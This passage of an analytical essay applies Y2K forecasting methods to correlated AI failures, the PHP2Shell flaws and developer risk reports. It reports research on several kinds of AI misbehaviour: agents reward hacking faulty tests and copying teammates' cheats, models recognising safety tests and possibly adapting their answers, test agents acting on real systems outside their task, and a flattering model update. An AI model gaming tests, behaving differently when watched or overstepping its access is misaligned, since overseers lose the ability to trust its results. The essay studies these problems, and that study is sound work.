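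More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. They aren't necessarily more dangerous overall, because they can still make fewer shared mistakes. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 30 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 percent, while two newer ones are each wrong on 10 percent and give the same wrong answer on 5 percent. The newer pair makes slightly fewer shared mistakes, but these are half of each model's errors, up from a fifth, so adding a second model helps less. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would make several correct models look wrong in the same way.

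*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two models are both right on 80 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8 of the other 20, their score is 0.4. Counting only the cases in which both models are wrong can mislead, because two models that are both wrong on just one question, and give the same answer to it, would score 100 percent. The study runs each model several times on every question, since a model may not give the same answer twice.

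AI models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. By the formula used earlier for the Cambridge departments, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three of them equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

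Some of the correlation between the models' errors is unavoidable, however, because all forecasters' errors depend on the same outcomes. Two people who give a 50 percent chance of heads before every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

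All these studies tested every model on the same questions. Organisations ask different questions at different times, and staff check some of the answers, so most shared mistakes in deployed systems will cause scattered harm, such as bad legal advice to one client at a time. Shared mistakes could cause simultaneous failures if an event such as a sudden fall in share prices or a change in tax law led many users to ask similar questions at once. None of the studies measured how often that happens.

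### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents often work in teams and read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments testing whether cheating can spread this way, all with designs and predictions fixed in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail that test. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

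The experiments involved 20,111 agents, but this counts an agent again in each round it worked. About 80 percent of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of the results for that model, taken from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
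| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When teams began with an empty record of past work, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given it.

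Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, or simply because it shows them a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Reversing the acceptance reduced cheating, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, so the method alone must have had some effect.

Other models varied widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. However, Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied reward hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

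Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no work carried an "accepted" label. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But the networks worked on only two problems, and on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so how far a cheat spreads evidently depends a lot on the task.

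The copying is a cascade, but it also resembles a common-mode failure because every live agent in the networks ran on the same model and was susceptible to the same bad example. A network of different models might have stopped the cheat at agents that did not copy it, but Vaid did not test one.

Warnings worked well if they came early. In teams with one unlabelled cheat on the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the cheat was marked as accepted on the record, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

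The experiments are good evidence that agents that behave well alone can behave badly in a team, so a developer that tests each agent separately will miss this problem. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in deployed systems, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest agent could pass. Agents in ordinary work can usually succeed without cheating, although real tests are sometimes faulty too.

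### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell. Under some conditions, the flaws let an outsider run programs on a website's server without logging in.

The flaws were human mistakes and, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), had been in PHP for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the first signs of trouble came in 2024, when a human developer noticed one of the flaws while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to attack this flaw. Each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the security team needed consensus to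 choose one. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

AI-assisted audits changed the problem's priority. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported on 11 August that attackers could exploit the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz sent a related report on 24 August. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* states that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find the flaw. In *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, Tredger (2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that the earlier researchers had been right to worry but could not work out an attack without AI.

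These nearly simultaneous discoveries suggest that defenders can't count on keeping such a flaw secret for long. When many people use similar models, they are likely to find similar flaws, and some of them will be attackers. Amazon later reported attempted attacks from 17 October, before the public knew of the flaws. Whittaker thought the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

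The developers gave the repair to large web hosts and other distributors in advance and planned to publish it only once those distributors were ready. Two days before the planned date, the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software supplier, of releasing the repair before everyone else was ready, which would have let attackers study it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. The developers brought the public release forward by a day.

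Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major sites affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan also went offline.

### Feared and recorded harm

Whittaker was among those who had expected a wave of hacked websites. The record up to early December is much milder:

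| Date in 2026 | What observers reported |
|---|---|
| 22 October | Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked |
| 23 October | Dozens of experts told Greig that no attempt had succeeded |
| Late October | Attacks had worked on decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass attacks |
| 23 November | Researchers had found a related PHP flaw |
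| 3 December | The press was still debating whether the industry had overreacted |

The October reports were easy to misread because companies used "exploitation" for both failed and successful attempts. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, notes that the security firm Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim, having seen only a small number of failed attempts. Counts of attempts are therefore a poor measure of harm. A few automated programs could make millions of attempts by trying the same ineffective method on one server after another.

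Later that month, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria, who had not yet seen a breach of a real organisation, explained that the evidence came from decoy servers set up to attract attackers. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported the related flaw in November. In TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in the headline whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", a question that would make little sense after a wave of break-ins. Undetected break-ins are still possible, since attackers who steal data have good reason to hide.

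Estimates of how many systems were at risk depended on what people counted. Greig reported an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive a repair. The company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing services on affected versions on 22 October and about 1 million on a repaired version. One address can host many services, and a system running an affected version was not necessarily open to attack, so neither figure was a forecast of break-ins.

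In the Censys count, only about 2 percent of services had the repair a day after its release, so repairs alone can't account for the lack of mass attacks that week. The main reason was probably that the flaws were hard to exploit. Most of the attack code in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions, and standard protections on real servers stopped it. Advance repairs at large hosts probably also helped, and may have protected more websites than the count suggests. Whittaker credits careful disclosure and luck.

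That luck may not last. The security firm VulnCheck had already found a way past one of the main protections, and researchers at the network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be fixed.

Temporarily closing a website could be sensible even though the attacks failed. Suppose closing for a day costs a firm $20,000 and a break-in would cost it $2 million. Closing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by at least 1 percentage point, and on 21 October few owners could have been confident that the risk was smaller than that. The case for staying closed weakened within days, as evidence accumulated that most attacks did not work.

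The strain on PHP's developers is likely to continue. Between 1 July and mid-October, their security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped them sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every repair. If AI finds flaws in several widely used programs at once, the small teams that maintain them might not keep up, and all their users would have to wait for repairs.

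### Which failures AI caused

PHP2Shell belongs in a history of AI and correlated failures because AI revealed how serious the problem was, which set off the rush to repair it. It would be misleading to say that AI caused it, since people wrote the flaws and millions of sites were exposed to them because they all used PHP. The outcome could have been much worse if attackers had found a working method first, so AI-assisted auditing may have prevented more harm than it caused, though there is no way to tell from this one event.

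OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users is a clearer case of a failure by the AI itself, because the model behaved badly and the company had to withdraw the update. Vaid's agents also misbehaved, but in experiments designed to encourage misbehavior.

Blame in the press or on social media is poor evidence of what caused an outage. People blamed AI for outages at Microsoft and in US aviation in November 2026, but neither should be counted as an AI failure unless a technical investigation traces it to an AI system. An ordinary fault at a large company, such as a broken network or a bad configuration, can affect many customers at once because they all depend on that company.

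Finding AI-written code in a failed system would not be enough to show that using AI caused the failure. Suppose AI writes 80 percent of the changes to a company's software, and ten changes cause outages in a year. About eight of those ten would be AI-written even if AI-written changes were as reliable as human-written ones. An investigator would have to compare how often each kind of change fails, and check whether human reviewers had approved the faulty one. If 1 in 5,000 AI-written changes caused an outage, compared with 1 in 10,000 similar human-written ones, that would be good evidence that AI had made outages more frequent. Showing that AI caused any particular outage would still take further evidence.

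## Applying the Y2K forecasting methods to AI

People arguing about AI in 2026 often bring up Y2K, some to dismiss fears about AI and others to urge preparation. Noll (2026) and Willies (2026) both assume that Y2K was mostly hype. In *Do I Worry about AI?*, Noll listed the "Y2K crisis" alongside virtual reality and the metaverse as things that were supposed to change everything, and worried more about people scaring themselves than about AI. In *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, Willies accepted that the date fault was real but argued that commercial interests had inflated the fear of it, and that companies now profit from fear of AI in the same way.

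Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, assumes the opposite. Dash credits technical experts with protecting everyone from the worst of the date fault, and wants a similar effort against the software flaws that AI is uncovering. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, also considers Y2K a challenge "successfully met", but focuses less on doomsday than on how much banks, telephone networks and other essential services are coming to depend on AI.

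Deciding whether Y2K was a real danger doesn't settle how to respond to AI, though. Noonan's *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, from late 2023, treated Y2K as a false alarm but still called for urgent action on AI. The technology vendor Resillion compared Y2K with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Resillion took the threat seriously and used Y2K to warn against responding out of fear.

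Both simple verdicts also leave out evidence against them. Dash does not explain why Italy had so few problems at the rollover after starting so late, and the dismissive writers do not mention the roughly 600 critical systems that Britain's Ministry of Defence had to fix.

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) draws on a longer history of false alarms, including several confident predictions of a third world war. Such lists are weaker evidence than they look, because if five independent disasters each had a 10 percent chance of happening, there would still be a 59 percent chance that none did (0.9⁵). Several of Mueller's examples also concern the same war, so they amount to one alarm.

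### Six features of the date fault

There are several ways AI could make many systems fail together, some much more like Y2K than others. This table compares the Y2K date fault with a faulty update to a widely used model, and with a flaw that AI finds in widely used software, as happened with PHP in October 2026.

| Feature | Date fault | Faulty model update | Software flaw found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
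| Known date | Yes, for most failures | The developer chooses it | No |
| Known mechanism | Yes | Usually only after the fault appears | Yes, once somebody finds the flaw |
| Countable systems | Roughly, and late | Direct customers, but not everyone they supply | Partly, by scanning the internet |
| Test that reproduces the trigger | Yes, for a single system | Partly, by rerunning old cases | Yes, if a working attack exists |
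| Repair that stays done | Mostly, apart from windowing | Until the next update | Until somebody finds a way round it |
| Fault that ignores defences | Yes | Not if the model behaves differently in tests | No, because attackers adapt |

Dash wrote that this time "we don't know what date the new millennium starts". That is true of undiscovered flaws, but a model update has a date, and customers who can stay on the old version can choose when to switch. If hospitals switched in different weeks, which they could not do with the date change in 2000, the first to switch could warn the rest.

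Software flaws may cause another rush like the one in 1999. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to expose decades of hidden flaws, which would require many critical updates at once. Specialists would then be as scarce as people feared they would be in January 2000. Organisations could put extra staff on duty for one night in 1999, but they can't keep them on duty indefinitely.

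The last row of the table probably shows the biggest difference. Brown and Campbell expected the great variety of software to prevent many programs from crashing in the same way. But variety may protect less against attackers than it used to. Dash argues that AI makes it easy to tailor an attack to each target's mix of software.

The history of the date fault suggests that forecasters could find shared faults early by reading technical standards. Loeb points out that two American standards, from 1968 and 1971, allowed programmers to write the year with two digits. The 1968 standard also mentioned extending the year to four digits when data covered more than one century. Someone who read it that year could have identified both the fault and the reason so many systems would share it, three decades before the rollover. It would be worth checking today's standards for connecting AI models to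 other software for shared faults in the same way.

### Chains of probability

The food company Kraft could estimate how often its controllers would fail because it had tested all 832 of them and counted at each step. AI developers reason through similar chains of steps, but without the counts. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an assessment of misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Every copy of a model would share such a tendency, so it could cause a common-mode failure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this is the most formal of the report's three risk assessments. The assessment consists of linked claims, rated in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely".

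Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how it trained the current models, and on its tests of their behaviour. It rates each of these as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence is twice as likely to appear if the model is aligned. If the pieces are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. If they are so closely related that they count as one, it falls only to 1 in 3. For example, tests of earlier models and tests of current ones would both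 mislead if the models had recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic lists, as one limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Such a chain would be more useful if each claim came with a number and a description of the cases it covers. Many Y2K forecasts went wrong because people applied a rate for one kind of device to another. The word "unlikely" can lead to the same mistake, since one reader may take it to mean 5 percent of models and another 30 percent.

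### Surveys and dependency maps

A forecaster would learn little about AI failures from a survey like Cambridge University's if most of the organisations surveyed used the same model, because 150 hospitals running the same model amount to a single case.

Surveys can measure exposure much better than failure. If 60 of 150 randomly chosen hospitals use a particular model, the true share among all hospitals is probably between 32 and 48 percent. Correlation between the hospitals' failures doesn't affect that estimate, because it concerns only which model they use.

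The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a useful check on the developers, but four companies are too few to estimate the rate of serious failures. If a survey of four independent companies found none, the true rate could still be as high as 53 percent. An assessment of developers also doesn't measure how many hospitals and banks depend on them.

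Applying the Y2K methods to AI would require a map of which organizations depend on which models. A hospital may buy dictation software from a vendor that uses another company's model, which runs on a third company's servers. The hospital may know only the vendor, just as power companies in the 1990s often knew nothing about the processors inside their equipment. A useful map would record the model and version, who decides when to update the model, and what staff would do without it. The map would need updating whenever a vendor changed models.

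Insurers and financial authorities are well placed to collect this information because they can require it as a condition of insurance cover or permission to trade. Asking which model a vendor uses should work better than asking whether a product is safe, as the Y2K letters did, because the answer is a checkable fact.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Setting a controller's clock forward worked as a test for the date fault because the controller could not detect that the date was false. AI models, however, increasingly suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's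 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. A tester who sees no bad behaviour in 1,000 tests would normally conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit rises to about 7 percent.

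The worst case may be too pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is being tested may behave the same way regardless. If a model suspects a test as often in ordinary use as it does in tests, it should also behave as well in ordinary use. Developers could therefore learn a lot by comparing how often a model suspects a test in the two settings.

This problem also matters less for ordinary mistakes than for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that misreads a blood test because of a faulty update will probably misread it whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Before accepting an update, a hospital could run the new version on last month's cases and compare its answers with the confirmed diagnoses. Using real records would help with the other problem too, because AIAIAI.FYI notes that a model can recognise a test from inconsistent data.

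More realistic tests can be dangerous, however. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs of a hacking test, agents with internet access acted against real people and systems outside the task. The institute had given them that access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It then paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Tighter controls make such tests safer, but may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

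### Early events without a calendar

The quiet months of 1999 were informative because Gartner had estimated what share of failures would occur by then. AI failures have no such schedule, so a forecaster can't tell whether a quiet year means the danger is small or has not arrived yet.

Growing use makes a record without failures even less reassuring. Suppose three years pass without a major correlated failure, and that such failures occur independently and in proportion to the amount of work people entrust to AI. If that amount stays the same, the 95 percent upper limit on expected failures in the next year is one. If it doubles every year, the first three years contain 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units of use and the next year contains 8, so the upper limit rises to 3.4.

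Smaller failures occur more often, so they give forecasters more to learn from. A developer could publish how many updates it withdrew, how long each fault lasted and how many customers each fault affected. Forecasters could then predict the next year's figures and compare their predictions with the results to see how reliable their forecasts are.

Developers also set thresholds in advance that are meant to act as warnings, but these are less clear than a date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe by speeding up research, including AI research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was low for its models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for AI research since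 its previous risk report. Changing a badly chosen threshold may be sensible, but in 1999 the start of the fiscal year was fixed, and nobody could dispute whether it had come.

### Self-reports and outside reviewers

Reports on Y2K readiness became more believable once auditors had checked them, and outsiders have begun to check AI developers' reports in a similar way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 argument did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

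In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August assessment that the risk was low, but their main reason was the models' limited abilities. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the risk will stay low when more capable models replace these.

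The October reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the veto power did no visible harm. But if a company can veto reviews, readers cannot know how many unfavourable ones it has stopped. METR had better terms for its November review of the research risk. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

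The August assessment also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review may catch errors in the argument, but it is poor protection against misalignment in Claude itself, for the same reason that a backup controller of the same design was poor protection against the date fault.

A more basic obstacle, which Cotra (2026) identified in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others can verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. In 1998 GAO made a similar complaint about federal agencies' Y2K reports, but the government could fix that problem by defining when a phase of work was complete. The AI problem is harder to fix, because a good score may mean only that training has taught a model to do well on that benchmark.

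AI developers' self-reports deserve the most trust on simple facts that outsiders can check, such as the date of an update or the number of customers who received it, and much less on whether a model has a hidden tendency that the developer's own tests would miss.

### A faulty update at many hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software that checks prescriptions, and 400 of them rely on the same AI model. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, a faulty update will cause wrong advice at more than half of those 400 hospitals for at least a week. The values below are invented, but the last column shows which ones people could measure today.

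| Step | Value | Where the number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per year | 10 | Measurable from release records |
| An update has a serious fault in checking prescriptions | 0.01 | Mostly a guess |
| Tests before release miss the fault | 0.3 | Measurable by planting known faults |
| A staged release also fails to reveal it | 0.5 | Mostly a guess |
| Hospital staff then fail to notice for a week | 0.2 | Measurable in a simulation with planted errors |

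Multiplying them gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.003, or about 1 in 330 a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two guesses. If the chance of a serious fault could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.05, and the chance that a staged release misses it from 0.2 to 0.9, the result ranges from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 37 a year.

Past updates would narrow the first guess only slightly. If a developer had released 60 updates and withdrawn one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the withdrawal rate would run from 0.04 to 9 percent. The reason for the withdrawal would matter too. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering, which is little evidence of how often an update would cause dosing errors.

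The chain also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster measures each defence separately, because a fault that passes the tests is probably subtle, and a staged release and busy staff are also likely to miss it. If their probabilities of missing a subtle fault are 0.9 and 0.8, the annual risk becomes 2.2 percent, about seven times the first answer. Testers should therefore test the next defence with the planted faults that got past the first. Each probability in Kraft's chain was also conditional on the steps before it.

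Surveys and maps can help estimate the scale of the harm. If 100 of the 400 hospitals wait a month before accepting updates, a fault that lasts a week will reach only the other 300. Hospitals that use the model through a second vendor would have to be added to the count. Hospital staff should also be asked whether they could still check prescriptions without the software, and then be made to try it. The power industry's Y2K drills found wrong emergency telephone numbers that no questionnaire would have revealed.

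For banks, the number that fail together matters even more. If one bank's fraud-detection model starts blocking good payments, a customer can pay with another bank's card. Suppose each customer has cards from two independently chosen banks. If banks with 40 percent of the cards use the faulty model, 16 percent of customers can't use either card. If banks with 80 percent of the cards use it, 64 percent can't. Doubling the model's market share quadruples the number of people who can't pay by card. A financial authority could measure that share today, though it could only guess the chance of a fault.

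### The case that Y2K teaches little

The Y2K methods that relied on the calendar worked largely because the fault was simple arithmetic with a known date, and AI lacks both advantages. A low number of AI failures in 2026 would be much weaker evidence about 2027 than a low number of failures in October 1999 was about accounting software in January 2000. But the worst errors in forecasting embedded failures, such as confusing a failed compliance test with a stopped machine, had nothing to do with the calendar. People can make the same error with AI by assuming that a wrong answer on a benchmark means an injured patient.

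*AI as Normal Technology* suggests a different objection. It argues that AI affects the economy only as people build applications and adopt them, and that each stage has a speed limit. If so, society may have time to learn from small failures, and fix on failure could be reasonable for many uses. However, slow adoption doesn't slow an update to a model that thousands of organisations already use. A hospital that took three years to decide to use a model could still receive a faulty update overnight.

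Some AI failures have closer precedents than Y2K. The 2024 CrowdStrike update, for example, is a better guide to how a bad update spreads and how long repairs take. Y2K is more useful for studying forecasts, because many people published numbers beforehand and some countries and firms did little to prepare. But it was only one event, so a method that gave a good answer may have done so by luck.

The most useful sceptical suggestion comes from Quiggin, who argued on the board of his government organisation in the 1990s for putting more effort into general risk management and less into a single bug. That was debatable for organisations with critical systems, which knew the fault in advance and could remove it. The argument is stronger for AI, where the fault is unknown. Suppose a hospital faces ten possible AI faults, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping its work this year. Eliminating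 one fault lowers the expected number of stoppages from 0.10 to 0.09. Training staff to work without the software lowers it to 0.05 if the training prevents half of the stoppages, whatever the fault.
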